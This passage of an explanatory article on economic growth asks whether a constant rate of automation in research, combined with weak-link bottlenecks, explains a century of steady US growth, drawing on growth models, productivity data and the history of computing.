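# Can a constant rate of automation explain steady economic growth?

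## What is the puzzle about automated research and steady growth?

Economic growth is the rise over time in what an economy produces, usually measured by gross domestic product (GDP) per person. In the United States, often taken to represent the technological frontier, GDP per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for some 150 years. Over much of that time, scientists and engineers have been handing parts of their work to computers, instruments and software. In most modern theory, long-run growth comes from new ideas, so in many standard models an economy should grow faster as machines do more of the research, but American growth did not speed up. One proposed answer is that growth stays constant when people hand over a constant fraction of their remaining tasks each year and every task is essential.

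In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2021) listed computers, lasers, laboratories and the internet among the tools that have automated research over the past hundred years or more, and observed that US growth rates had not increased. He allowed that growth might already have slowed without those tools, though nobody knows. In a 2026 article quoted on the blog Conversable Economist (2026), Jones points out that a desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive.

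### Growth rates, productivity and ideas

Growth compounds because each year's increase builds on the previous year's level. At 2 percent a year, income doubles about every 35 years and reaches nearly 20 times its starting level after 150 years. At 3 percent, it reaches about 84 times its starting level over the same period. A permanent change of one percentage point in the growth rate would therefore be hard to miss in a record this long.

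Many improvements raise income without permanently raising its growth rate. Suppose a reform makes an economy 10 percent more productive and takes ten years to spread. Growth runs about one percentage point higher for that decade and then returns to its old rate, while income stays 10 percent above the path it would otherwise have followed. Economists call this a level effect, as opposed to a growth effect, which changes the growth rate permanently. In a century of data, a series of level effects can look exactly like a growth effect.

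Some growth comes from using more machines and more workers. Economists subtract these contributions of capital and labor from output growth and attribute the rest to total factor productivity (TFP). New technology raises TFP, but so do changes that involve no invention. For example, if employers stop shutting talented women out of skilled professions, the same people and machines produce more.

Ideas can sustain growth because any number of people can use the same idea at once. To raise the output of a million workers with computers, a firm needs a million computers, but somebody has to write the spreadsheet program only once. Economists call this property nonrivalry, and Paul Romer built it into growth theory in 1990. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, but on the number of machines per worker.

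### Tasks, automation and weak links

Economists who study automation divide production into tasks, the steps that go into making a good or finding an idea. A task is automated when it switches from people to machines, which happens when machines become the cheaper way to do it. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives an example from the factory, spot-welding robots in car plants, and one from research, AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

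The share automated, written β, is the fraction of tasks that machines do. The automation rate, written x, is the fraction of the tasks still in human hands that passes to machines in a year:

x = (dβ/dt) / (1 − β)

The rate x is a share of the tasks people still do, so at a constant x, machines take over a smaller share of all tasks each year. If x is 2 percent and people still do half of all tasks, machines take over 1 percent of all tasks that year. If people do only a tenth, machines take over 0.2 percent. At a constant 2 percent, the human share halves about every 35 years and never reaches zero.

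The economy's gain from a faster machine depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. In an example with two equally weighted tasks, a machine does one and a person does the other. Total output starts at 1, and the machine's output then rises while the person's stays the same.

| Output of the machine's task | Total output, σ = 0.5 | Total output, σ = 1 | Total output, σ = 2 |
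|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as much | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 times as much | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 times as much | 1.98 | 10 | 30.25 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

With σ at 0.5, total output equals 1/(0.5/m + 0.5), where m is the multiple in the first column. As m grows, 0.5/m shrinks toward zero and the denominator approaches 0.5, so output can never more than double. Output has a ceiling for any σ below 1, though its level varies, because a task that improves slowly limits total output however fast the others improve. Economists call such tasks weak links. The best-known example comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because rubber seals had turned brittle in the cold.

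Incomes shift along with output. When the machine in the example produces ten times as much and σ is 0.5, the price of its task falls so far that the task's share of total income drops from 50 percent to about 9 percent, and the person's share rises to 91 percent. Computers in the United States fit this pattern. Jones (2026) showed in lecture slides, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, that information technology still earns only a few percent of value added, because falling prices have offset its spread into every workplace. Conversable Economist puts spending on software at about 2 percent of the US economy. If σ were 0.5, unlimited free software would make the economy only about 2 percent richer.

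The evidence that σ lies below 1 is reasonable but indirect. Jones and Tonetti cite Alwyn Young's estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity between capital and labor, and Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, put it at no more than 1. Both figures are for capital and labor as a whole. The elasticity between research tasks, such as running an experiment and choosing which experiment to run, could be higher or lower.

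### The idea production function

Growth theorists describe research with an equation of its own, the idea production function. In its simplest form it reads

dA/dt = S·A^φ

Here A is the stock of ideas, S is the research input (for now, the number of researchers) and dA/dt is the addition to the stock in a year. The exponent φ measures how past discoveries affect new ones. If φ is positive, existing knowledge helps researchers find more, as when calculus helps a physicist. If φ is negative, earlier generations have made the easy discoveries, so each new one takes more work.

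Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of ideas:

g = S / A^(1 − φ)

For g to stay constant, the top and the bottom of this fraction must grow at the same rate. The top grows at the growth rate of researchers and the bottom at (1 − φ) times g. Hence, in the long run,

g = (growth rate of researchers) / (1 − φ)

The research difficulty is 1 − φ. If it equals 3, the number of researchers must grow by 6 percent a year to keep ideas growing by 2 percent. Idea growth tends toward the rate given by the formula, because when ideas grow faster than that, A^(1 − φ) grows faster than S and idea growth slows.

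These models are called semi-endogenous because growth comes from research inside the model but lasts only as long as research input keeps rising. In the long run, the number of researchers cannot grow faster than the population. If a government doubles the share of people in research, ideas grow twice as fast at first, but the gain fades. Jones calculated that in an economy growing at 2 percent, with a long-run rate of 1 percent, growth falls halfway to that rate in 14 years if the research difficulty is 3, and in 203 years if it is 0.2.

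### Why automation should raise growth

A single batch of extra researchers brings only a temporary gain. Better laboratory instruments are different because the number of machines, unlike the number of researchers, grows with output. A richer economy builds more instruments and computers, and if these do research tasks, part of the research input grows with the economy.

The consequence is easiest to see when σ is 1, as in Joseph Zeira's 1998 model of automation in the production of goods. In Jones's version of that model, machines do a share β of the tasks and technology improves at a fixed rate. Long-run growth of income per person then equals that rate divided by 1 − β. Better technology raises output, some of the extra output goes into new machines, and those machines raise output again. This further increase is larger when machines can do more of the tasks. If β rose from a third to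 a half, an economy growing at 2 percent would eventually grow at about 2.7 percent, and the share of income going to the owners of capital would also rise from a third to a half.

Despite assembly lines, tractors, forklifts and computers, growth stayed close to 2 percent in the twentieth century, and the capital share was roughly stable until 1980 and perhaps until 2000. Economists call these two regularities Kaldor facts, after Nicholas Kaldor.

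Jones then moved the same structure into research. Machines do a share β of the research tasks, and the stock of machines keeps pace with total output, which grows at g plus the growth rate of the population, n. Research input now grows at β(g + n) + (1 − β)n, or more simply n + βg. Setting this equal to (1 − φ)g, as before, gives

g = n / (1 − φ − β)

So every rise in β raises the growth rate permanently. With a research difficulty of 3 and constant population growth, moving from a quarter of research tasks automated to three quarters would raise the growth rate by 22 percent. With a difficulty of 1, it would triple the growth rate. If β reaches 1 − φ, no constant growth rate exists and growth explodes. The extent to which the historical record troubles this model therefore depends heavily on the research difficulty. At 3, the missing acceleration is a few tenths of a percentage point, which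 other changes could hide, but nothing could hide the larger acceleration implied by values near 1.

These formulas assume that σ equals 1, so plentiful machine work can always compensate for scarce human work. When σ is below 1, the human tasks limit total output, and automation can continue while the growth rate stays constant.

### The explanation that leaves automation out

Most growth economists have explained steady growth without mentioning automation. In their account, the number of researchers has grown while each researcher has achieved less, and the two trends have roughly offset each other.

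The best-known measurements come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues, a 2017 working paper published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020. They tested an assumption in many growth models, that a constant number of researchers can produce constant exponential growth. They measured research output as US TFP growth, decade by decade from the 1930s. To measure research input, they divided national investment in intellectual property (mostly research and development, but also software, books, music and films) by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college, which gives the number of skilled people the money could have hired. Research productivity is the output divided by the input.

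Since the 1930s, research effort in this sense has risen by a factor of 23, or 4.3 percent a year, and research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41, or 5.1 percent a year. Most of the fall follows directly from the rise in effort, because research productivity would have dropped by a factor of 23 even if TFP growth had stayed constant. Slower TFP growth accounts for the remaining factor of a little under 2.

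Aggregate figures can't rule out the old assumption that research productivity is constant, because researchers may be spread over more and more products while the effort devoted to each is as productive as ever. Bloom and colleagues therefore also studied individual products and firms. The density of transistors on computer chips doubled about every two years for decades, a growth rate of some 35 percent a year, but keeping up that pace eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by about 5 percent a year for seed yields, with similar declines for treatments of cancer and heart disease. It also fell in more than 85 percent of the firms sampled. In the published version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) reported that ideas were getting harder to find everywhere they looked. According to a passage from that version, reprinted in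 the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), research productivity halves every 13 years, so the country must double its research effort every 13 years just to keep income growing at a constant rate.

These numbers can also be used to estimate the research difficulty. Jones derived a value of about 3 for the US economy as a whole, 0.2 for computer chips, and 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans. In *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, Fernald and Jones (2014) used somewhat different data, in which the economy grew by 1.61 percent a year and the number of researchers rose by 4.2 percent, which implies a difficulty of about 2.6.

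The steady growth of the last century can therefore be explained arithmetically without automation, since effort growing at 4.3 percent a year, divided by a difficulty of 3, gives TFP growth of about 1.4 percent. But this is not evidence that automation had no effect, because the difficulty was itself calculated by dividing effort growth by TFP growth. If better tools had added the equivalent of another 1 percent a year to research input, the data would look the same, but the true difficulty would be about 3.7. Bloom and colleagues' measure of effort makes the effect of automation even harder to identify, because it converts a laboratory's spending on machines into the number of researchers the money could have hired. They found that growth has required rapidly rising research spending, but their data could not separate how much harder ideas have become to find from how much machines have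 helped.

### Education and research intensity

Steady growth is more puzzling than it looks because the share of people in research cannot rise forever. Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, starts from two changes that, in standard theory, should each have made growth at least temporarily faster. The share of American adults who had finished high school rose from less than a quarter in 1940 to more than 80 percent in 1993. The share of workers in research and development had also roughly tripled since 1950, to more than 0.75 percent. Yet income per person stayed on its trend line.

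Jones's solution was that the growth trend already includes the effect of rising schooling and research intensity. Each increase boosts growth temporarily, and if the increases continue steadily for decades, the boosts can combine into a constant growth rate well above what the economy could sustain indefinitely. He calls this a constant growth path. On a balanced growth path, by contrast, growth could continue at the same rate forever with schooling and the research share unchanged.

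He measured how much each source contributed to the growth of US output per hour between 1950 and 1993. He counted researchers in five large economies (the United States, Japan, West Germany, France and Britain) because Americans also use ideas from abroad. His 2021 review has a rougher calculation for GDP per person since the 1950s, which includes two more sources.

| Source of growth (percentage points a year) | Output per hour, 1950–1993 | GDP per person, since the 1950s |
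|---|---|---|
| Rising education | 0.63 | 0.5 |
| Rising share of workers in research | 0.97 | 0.7 |
| Growth of the population or workforce | 0.32 | 0.3 |
| Rising share of people in work | not included | 0.2 |
| Better use of talent and capital | not included | 0.3 |
| Capital and other | 0.08 | 0 |
| Total | 2.00 | 2.0 |

Education's contribution is estimated from wages. An extra year of school raises a worker's output by about 5 to 7 percent, and Americans gained a little under one year per decade over the twentieth century, which added about half a point of growth a year. The research items are calculated from the idea production function. In both calculations, only the third row, around 0.3 points, could last indefinitely. If the other sources run out, growth would eventually fall to about 0.3 percent a year. Some of them may be running out. Schooling has levelled off among recent generations,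 and growth in US research employment slowed from 3.4 percent a year between 1981 and 2003 to 2.1 percent between 2003 and 2018.

The table has no row for automation, so any contribution from machines in research would be included in the research rows. The columns would add up to 2 with or without such a contribution. In the first column, Jones chose the strength of the link between researchers and ideas so that the parts would sum exactly. In the second, he assumed a value for that link and let the growth of research intensity make up the difference. He calls the second calculation back-of-the-envelope and says research effort is probably undercounted, since the statistics leave out activities such as starting a new firm.

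The accounting makes automation a more attractive explanation in one respect. Schooling and the research share have limits that the economy may be approaching, whereas automation can continue for a very long time if machines take over only a fraction of the remaining tasks each year. The accounting is also consistent with a gloomier reading, which Jones sketches in his 2026 slides, that electricity, semiconductors and the internet may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI may be the next invention to do so for a while.

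### How steady has growth been?

The 2 percent figure is an average over booms and slumps, including the Great Depression and the rebound around the Second World War. Jones's 2002 paper gives the growth of US income per person as 1.75 percent a year from 1870 to 1929 and 1.95 percent from 1950 to 1994. Within the later period, it was 2.20 percent in the 1950s and 1960s and 1.74 percent after 1970. Over 35 years, a half-point gap in growth changes income by nearly a fifth. The gap is also larger than the acceleration that the simple model of automated research gives for a difficulty of 3, so the record is much stronger evidence against a large speed-up than against a small one.

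TFP has grown less steadily than income. Its growth slowed after the early 1970s, recovered in the second half of the 1990s and weakened again from about 2003. Bloom and colleagues cite the economist Robert Gordon, who regards the strong years from 1996 to 2004 as a temporary blip. Thomas Philippon, quoted by the Foundation for American Innovation, raises a more radical doubt. He argues that TFP rises by a roughly constant amount each year, so its percentage growth declines as the level rises. He finds only one break in the US series in 130 years, around 1930, after electricity had spread through industry. If he is right, automation has not kept TFP's growth rate constant, and the puzzle is why that rate declines slowly with rare upward jumps.

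American productivity growth has recently run above trend, though unevenly. Batten, in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, put the growth of output per hour at 2.7 percent a year from the start of 2023 to the third quarter of 2025. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gave a preliminary figure of 2.8 percent for the four quarters to the end of 2025. The revised figure, reported in Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*, was 2.5 percent, with an average of 2.1 percent for 2025 as a whole. Quartz (2026) reported an annualized rate of only 0.3 percent for the first quarter of 2026, compared with 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2025. Output per hour is not the same as income per person or TFP, and quarterly rates are volatile and get revised. Growth of 2.7 percent a year instead of 2 percent for almost three years adds about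 2 percent to the level of productivity, which is well within what earlier upswings achieved before they ended.

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that growth has been less steady in England and in Western Europe as a whole than in the United States. Over longer periods, growth has not been steady at all. In the estimates Davidson uses, annual growth in total world output first passed 0.03 percent around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. These figures include population growth, and those for early centuries are far less reliable than modern statistics. Still, few dispute that growth accelerated with the Industrial Revolution, and Trammell and Korinek describe constant exponential growth as a recent anomaly over a long enough horizon.

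Davidson explains the acceleration and its end with the same kind of idea-based model. For most of history, more output allowed more people to survive, more people had more ideas, and those ideas raised output further, so the number of potential inventors grew faster as the economy grew. Around 1880, families in the leading economies began to have fewer children as they got richer. More output no longer meant more people, and growth stopped accelerating within a few decades. Machines that do research could restore the feedback between output and ideas, since a richer economy builds more of them. Davidson therefore thinks a century of steady growth is weak grounds for ruling out another acceleration.

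## Which research tasks have been automated since the mid-twentieth century?

Electronic computers began taking over arithmetic in the 1940s, and automatic sequencers began taking over the reading of DNA in the 1980s. Around 2020, software began to predict protein shapes that had taken biologists years of lab work to determine. Good records of speed and cost exist for a few of these tasks, but nobody seems to have measured what share of research as a whole machines do, or how that share has changed.

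### Calculation

In the 1930s and 1940s, laboratories hired people called "computers" to work through equations with printed tables, slide rules and desk calculators. The Langley aeronautical laboratory in Hampton, Virginia, started its first computer pool in 1935 with five women (McLennan and Gainer, 2012, *When the Computer Wore a Skirt*). A much larger group worked for the US Army at the University of Pennsylvania's Moore School of Electrical Engineering. It calculated the paths of shells for firing tables, the booklets in which gunners looked up the gun angle needed for a given distance. Kathleen McNulty, who joined in 1942 with a mathematics degree, recalled about a hundred women working in two shifts, each picking up the trajectories the previous shift had left unfinished (Fritz, *The Women of ENIAC*).

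Calculating one trajectory with a desk calculator took 12 hours, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *The Need for Speed*, or up to 40 hours, according to the American Physical Society. The university's differential analyzer, a mechanical calculating machine, took about half an hour. ENIAC, the electronic computer unveiled there in February 1946, took 30 seconds, making it 1,400 to 4,800 times as fast as a person with a calculator.

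*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) tracks the cost of calculation from pencil and paper to the computers of 2006. Its unit of speed is roughly that of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds. The last column of the table gives the cost of the work such a person could do in a million seconds, or 278 hours.

| Period | Speed (person = 1) | Cost of 278 hours of hand calculation (2006 dollars) |
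|---|---|---|
| By hand | 1 | 458 |
| 1900–1939 | 18 | 92 |
| 1940–1949 | 1,670 | 26 |
| 1960–1969 | 2.9 million | 0.03 |
| 1980–1989 | 150 million | 0.00005 |
| 2000–2006 | 839 billion | 0.0000000001 |

Nordhaus estimates that productivity in calculation began growing faster in about 1944. Until then, it had grown by around 3 percent a year, much like productivity in the rest of the economy. In the slowest decade since, the 1970s, it grew by 22 percent a year. He warns that the figures from before 1945 may contain large errors, and his cost figures exclude software. Coyle and Hampton (2023) found in *Twenty-first century progress in computing* that the cost of computing was still falling rapidly, though more slowly since the mid-2010s.

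ENIAC automated the human computers' arithmetic, but people still had to choose the method and check the answers, and they now had to program the machine too. In 1945 the Army picked six women from the Moore School group to do the programming. They had no manuals, so they learned the machine from its block diagrams, and in time they could trace a fault almost to the individual vacuum tube. Two of them calculated a trajectory by hand, in exactly the steps ENIAC would follow, so that they could check the machine's results. The night before the public demonstration, the program kept calculating after the shell should have hit the ground. Betty Snyder, one of the six, worked out the cause overnight and fixed it the next morning by flipping one switch.

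Preparing a problem now took far longer than solving it. In recollections published on a Columbia University page about the history of computing, the mathematician Franz Alt wrote that plugging in the wires for a new problem took several days and checking them took many more. The operators therefore changed problems only once every few weeks. In March 1948, about two years after ENIAC's debut, they adopted a simpler method of coding that saved human time but made the machine several times slower. According to an account quoted in Shape of Code's *A 1948 viewpoint on developer vs computer time* (2018), easier programming and other advantages far outweighed the lost speed.

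Hand calculation eventually died out as an occupation, as Smithsonian Magazine's *Hidden Figures and Human Computers* (2018) recounts, though some of the people who did it moved to electronic computing. Lila Todd, who had supervised hand calculation at the Moore School, later programmed ENIAC and its successors. Dorothy Vaughan ran a unit of African American women computers at NACA, the forerunner of NASA. When demand for hand calculation fell, she joined the division that worked with electronic computers and became an expert in FORTRAN programming, according to the Computer History Museum's *Hidden Figures No Longer*.

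### Statistics, searching and sequencing

Statistical analysis is mostly arithmetic, so computers took it over too. Benjamin Jones (2026), in *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, said that software runs a regression on a million observations in a few seconds, while doing the matrix calculations by hand would take him his entire life and he would make mistakes. (Benjamin Jones, of Northwestern University, is a different economist from Charles Jones.) Benjamin Jones doubts that economists now learn about the economy ten times as fast as they did before statistical software, but he concedes that this is hard to measure. Researchers still have to find a good question, data that bear on it and a way to tell cause from correlation.

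Researchers used to search the literature by leafing through printed indexes in a library. The US National Library of Medicine put its index on a computer in 1964, opened it to online searches in 1971 and made it free on the web in 1997. Finding papers now takes seconds, but reading them and judging whether to believe them takes about as long as before.

In the late 1970s, scientists sequenced DNA by reading its letters by eye from bands on a gel. Automatic sequencers arrived in the second half of the 1980s. Sequencing a human genome cost roughly $100 million in 2001 and about $1,000 by the mid-2010s, a fall comparable to that in the cost of computing. Cheap sequencing left biologists with more data than they knew how to interpret. According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science*, automated sequencing created demand for new scientific skills and even new disciplines, such as bioinformatics,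 the analysis of biological data by computer.

Drug companies automated another kind of bench work at about the same time. In high-throughput screening, robots test large collections of compounds to see which ones act on a biological target, such as a protein involved in a disease. They can test tens of thousands of compounds a day, whereas a laboratory working by hand might have tested a few dozen a week. The compounds they identify are only starting points for drug development, and most never become medicines.

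Chip designers have used software to lay out circuits for decades, and AI has sped up this step further. *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (Oettl 2026) reports that circuit layout and routing now take hours instead of months. People still decide what the chip is for and choose its architecture, and the factory still has to produce chips that work reliably. Even with design software, progress in chips takes a lot of research effort. Bloom and colleagues found that this effort rose steeply during the same decades in which the software spread.

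### Protein structure and the search for drugs

A protein's shape largely determines what it does, so knowing the shape helps chemists design a drug that acts on the protein. Finding the shape by experiment could take years. The AI program AlphaFold predicts it in seconds.

Biologists now do fewer experiments solely to find a protein's basic shape, but much of the surrounding work remains. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) describes the steps in designing a cancer drug. Researchers must identify the mutation that drives the cancer and learn what the protein does, which also depends on chemical changes after the cell makes it. They may still need electron microscopes and magnetic resonance to observe it. Then they must find a compound that disrupts the cancer with few side effects, and test it in cells, animals and patients.

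According to Oettl, the last step is now the bottleneck, with clinical trials taking more than ten years and costing about $2 billion per drug. Suppose a project used to take 15 years, including two to find the protein's structure. Finding the structure instantly would shorten the project by 13 percent. The gain may be even smaller, because some of the work on structure may have overlapped with other steps. In software, by contrast, AI can also do the testing on a computer, so a program can go through the whole cycle thousands of times without waiting for a laboratory or a factory.

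### Measuring the automated share

The most direct method would be to list the tasks in a field and count those that machines do. Benjamin Jones points to PaperBench, a 2025 test in which AI systems tried to replicate 20 machine learning papers. The test split the work into 8,316 separately graded tasks, and the best system managed 21 percent of them. A study like this gives a figure for the share automated, β, but only for one kind of research at one date. The figure also depends on how finely the test divides the work and on whether quick tasks such as formatting count as much as those that take a month of thought.

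Over longer periods, the list of research tasks changes. The economist Bronwyn Hall, in a comment summarized by Benjamin Jones, gives the example of particle physics. Computing transformed some of its central tasks, but people still do a large share of the important ones, and new tools can create new human tasks. If a laboratory has ten tasks and machines take over four, the share automated is 40 percent. If the machines also create five new tasks for people, such as programming and maintenance, the share is 4 out of 15, or 27 percent, though a historian who counted only the original ten tasks would still get 40 percent.

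A second measure of automation is the share of research spending that goes to machines. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, report that equipment and software have made up only about 4 percent of direct research spending at US universities since 2010. In 2020 the share was around 6 percent in science and engineering overall, 14 percent in chemistry and 15 percent in physics. They cite a similar study of Belgian companies, in which capital's share was below 15 percent.

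They compared these figures with deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, using data on 151 computer-vision models published between 2012 and 2021. In the combined data, 1 percent more computing was associated with 0.15 to 0.18 percent faster progress. A 1 percent increase in the research team's human capital, inferred from the researchers' publication records, was associated with 0.28 to 0.30 percent faster progress. A company that divided its budget between computing and researchers in proportion to these estimates would spend a little over a third of it on computing. Across all their estimates, that share ranged from 29 to 44 percent.

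By one estimate, TFP growth would rise to between 2.1 and 2.4 percent a year, from an average of 1.2 percent since 1948, if all American research became as dependent on computing as image recognition research. The estimate relies on the feedback between output and research machines described in the previous section. It also assumes that fields such as medicine would respond to computing as image recognition did, which seems unlikely where trials on patients limit the speed of research. The data end in 2021, so the estimate is also dated.

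Benjamin Jones uses a much higher figure for research in general. In American and OECD statistics, labor accounts for around two-thirds of research spending, and the remaining third includes buildings and materials as well as machines. Capital's share in research is therefore anywhere between 4 percent and a third, depending on the definition, and neither figure measures how it has changed since 1950.

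Staffing records are a third possibility, but they can mislead in both directions. When McNulty arrived at the Moore School in 1942, her office held about 12 women and four men. The group grew to around a hundred people during the war because the Army needed more and more tables, even though the differential analyzer was already doing part of the work. Judged by its staff, the laboratory was becoming less automated. A count of economists would also miss the automation of regression, because economists kept their job title while the arithmetic disappeared from their work. Oettl describes the same difference in offices after spreadsheets arrived. Employment of bookkeepers, who mainly calculated, fell, while employment of management analysts, who calculated in order to give advice, rose.

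### Benjamin Jones's framework

The share automated is only one of three quantities in Benjamin Jones's model of a laboratory with a fixed budget. The second is the machines' cost advantage, c, which is how much more work a dollar buys from a machine than from a researcher on the tasks that machines do. The third is the strength of bottlenecks, which corresponds to the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 0.5, the laboratory's rate of progress, compared with that of a laboratory without machines, is

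1 / (β/√c + 1 − β)²

In one of his examples, machines do half of the tasks and receive a third of the budget. This implies that c is 4, since β/√c is then 0.25, a third of the bracketed total of 0.75. The laboratory makes progress 1/0.75², or 1.78, times as fast as it would without machines. If the machines became infinitely productive at the tasks they already do, β/√c would drop to zero and the rate would rise to 1/0.5², or 4, which is 2.25 times as fast as before.

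In the previous section's two-task example, unlimited machine output could only double the total. The limit here is 4 because the laboratory can also move its researchers. Once machines do half of the tasks at no cost, the whole budget can pay people to work on the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as much labor. This second doubling matters for growth theory because it means automation makes a given number of researchers more effective even when σ is below 1.

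The same starting point gives very different results for other kinds of progress in machines.

| Change in the machines | Rate of progress (start = 1) |
|---|---|
| Infinitely productive at half of the tasks they already do | 1.44 |
| Infinitely productive at all the tasks they already do | 2.25 |
| No more productive, but take over all human tasks | 2.25 |
| Infinitely productive, and take over a quarter of human tasks | 4 |
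| Infinitely productive, and take over nine-tenths of human tasks | 225 |

The first row allows for the telescopes, centrifuges and buildings that laboratories depend on and AI cannot improve. All the figures show the immediate effect, part of which fades if ideas get harder to find.

On these numbers, a laboratory gains little from improving machines that are already good, and most of the remaining gain comes from automating more tasks. That would explain how the cost of calculation could fall by a factor of trillions without a comparable jump in discovery. This explanation requires σ to be well below 1, however, and the evidence on that is mixed. Benjamin Jones cites his own work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of scientific and technological fields and implies a σ of about 0.5 in the median field. But that study compared teams made up of different people, so it measures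 how far a strong colleague makes up for a weak one. Besiroglu and colleagues studied machines, and found a σ between computing and scientists of about 1, or slightly more, in computer vision. At that value, better machines can raise research output without limit, even if no more tasks are automated. But computer vision experiments run on computers, so the field may be a poor guide to chemistry or medicine.

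Oettl's account of drug discovery has the same uncertainty. He writes research productivity as the product of four stages: finding a question, an idea, a design and a test. Doubling productivity at any stage therefore doubles the total, however slow the other stages are. But he also describes a bottleneck in clinical trials that holds back the whole process however good the designs become, and modeling that would need a formula with σ below 1.

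The model also shows why research budgets are a poor measure of automation. With β at one half and σ at 0.5, the machines' share of the budget falls as they get cheaper, from 33 percent when c is 4 to 9 percent when c is 100 and 1 percent when c is 10,000. Anyone who saw only the accounts would conclude that the laboratory had nearly stopped using machines, even though they still did half of its work. In this model the machines' share of spending can never exceed their share of tasks, so a budget gives at best a lower limit for β.

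### No long record of the automation rate

There appears to be no long time series on the automation of research. Benjamin Jones leaves measuring β in each field to future work. Economists have estimated automation rates for the whole economy, but those estimates do not isolate research.

Nordhaus's series comes closest in length, but it tracks the cost of only one task, calculation. The share of tasks automated rose when machines took over calculation from people. After that, machines became another million times faster, but the share rose further only where cheap calculation let them take over other tasks, such as laying out a circuit or predicting the shape of a protein. His data cannot show how many such tasks there were or when each was automated.

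Even good estimates of β for two dates would give only the average automation rate, x, between them, and would not show whether the rate was constant. If machines did 10 percent of research tasks in 1950 and 50 percent in 2025, x averaged 0.8 percent a year. If they did 80 percent in 2025, it averaged 2 percent. Either average is consistent with decades of rapid automation and decades with almost none. Automation in single fields has often come in bursts, as it did for calculation after 1944 and for protein structure around 2020. Bursts in different fields might average out to a steady rate across all of research, but nobody has shown that they did, so the constant rate is an assumption.

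## How does a constant automation rate produce constant growth?

If the automation rate, x, is constant, machines take over the same fraction of people's remaining tasks every year. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, showed that growth then settles at a constant rate, provided that σ is below 1 and machines are plentiful enough. They derived the result first for an economy that automates the production of goods and then for one that automates research. The mathematics is much the same, but automating research at the same rate can add far less to growth, because ideas get harder to find.

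### Automating the production of goods

The goods model has a fixed workforce, L, and a stock of capital (machines), K. Output comes from a large number of equally weighted tasks. One unit of labor produces one unit of any task, and one unit of capital produces one unit of any task that machines can do. Machines never get better at the tasks they can already do, so automation is the only technical progress.

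Firms spread their machines evenly over the automated tasks and their workers evenly over the rest. Each automated task therefore gets K/β units of capital, and each human task gets L/(1 − β) units of labor. Total output is

Y = [β·(K/β)^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − β)·(L/(1 − β))^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

With σ at 0.5, this simplifies to

Y = 1 / (β²/K + (1 − β)²/L)

When machines take over another task, the same stock of capital is spread over more tasks and the same workers cover fewer, so each automated task gets less capital and each human task gets more labor. As long as the human tasks are the scarce ones, concentrating the workers adds more output than spreading the machines takes away.

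The gain is easiest to calculate when capital is so plentiful that only the human tasks limit output. The term with K then drops out, leaving

Y = L / (1 − β)^(1/(1−σ))

The right-hand side is effective labor, the workforce scaled up because automation has concentrated it on fewer tasks. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is 2, so effective labor quadruples when people go from doing half of all tasks to doing a quarter. Output doubles once because each remaining human task has twice as many workers, and doubles again because half as many scarce tasks limit it. The same two doublings produced the limit of 4 in Benjamin Jones's model of a laboratory.

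At a constant automation rate, the human share of tasks, 1 − β, shrinks by x a year. Labor per task therefore grows at x, and the falling number of scarce tasks adds xσ/(1 − σ). Together,

growth of effective labor = x + xσ/(1 − σ) = x/(1 − σ)

If σ is 0.5 and x is 1 percent, effective labor grows 2 percent a year even though the number of workers and their skills stay the same.

Spreading the machines over more tasks can reduce effective capital only so far. In the same example, going from half of all tasks automated to all of them cuts effective capital to a quarter, and after that there are no more tasks to automate. Effective labor can grow without limit, because 1 − β can keep halving forever. In the long run, automation therefore has the same effect on output as a steady rise in workers' productivity.

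This matters because Hirofumi Uzawa proved in 1961 that growth with constant income shares requires technical progress that, in effect, multiplies labor. Taken literally, this means that workers get faster every year while their machines stay the same. Trammell (2023), in *Evaluation 2 of 'Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth'*, calls that picture absurd and praises the model for offering a believable alternative, in which labor becomes more productive because people leave more and more tasks to machines. Trammell also found several errors in the paper, but none overturns its main conclusions. Charles Jones has corrected them in a copy on his website.

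The table shows an economy with one unit of labor, a σ of 0.5 and an automation rate of 1 percent. At that rate, the human share of tasks halves about every 69 years. Capital quadruples over each of these periods, growing as fast as effective labor.

| Tasks left to people | Capital | Output per automated task | Output per human task | Total output | Annual growth since previous row | Labor's share of income |
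|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 20 | 2 | 3.6 | – | 91% |
| 25% | 40 | 53 | 4 | 13.1 | 1.85% | 82% |
| 12.5% | 160 | 183 | 8 | 49.0 | 1.91% | 77% |
| 6.25% | 640 | 683 | 16 | 189 | 1.95% | 74% |
| Close to 0% | Still growing | Still growing | Still growing | Still growing | 2% | 71% |

Growth approaches 2 percent gradually because the thinner spread of capital still costs something in the early rows.

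### Why labor keeps most of the income

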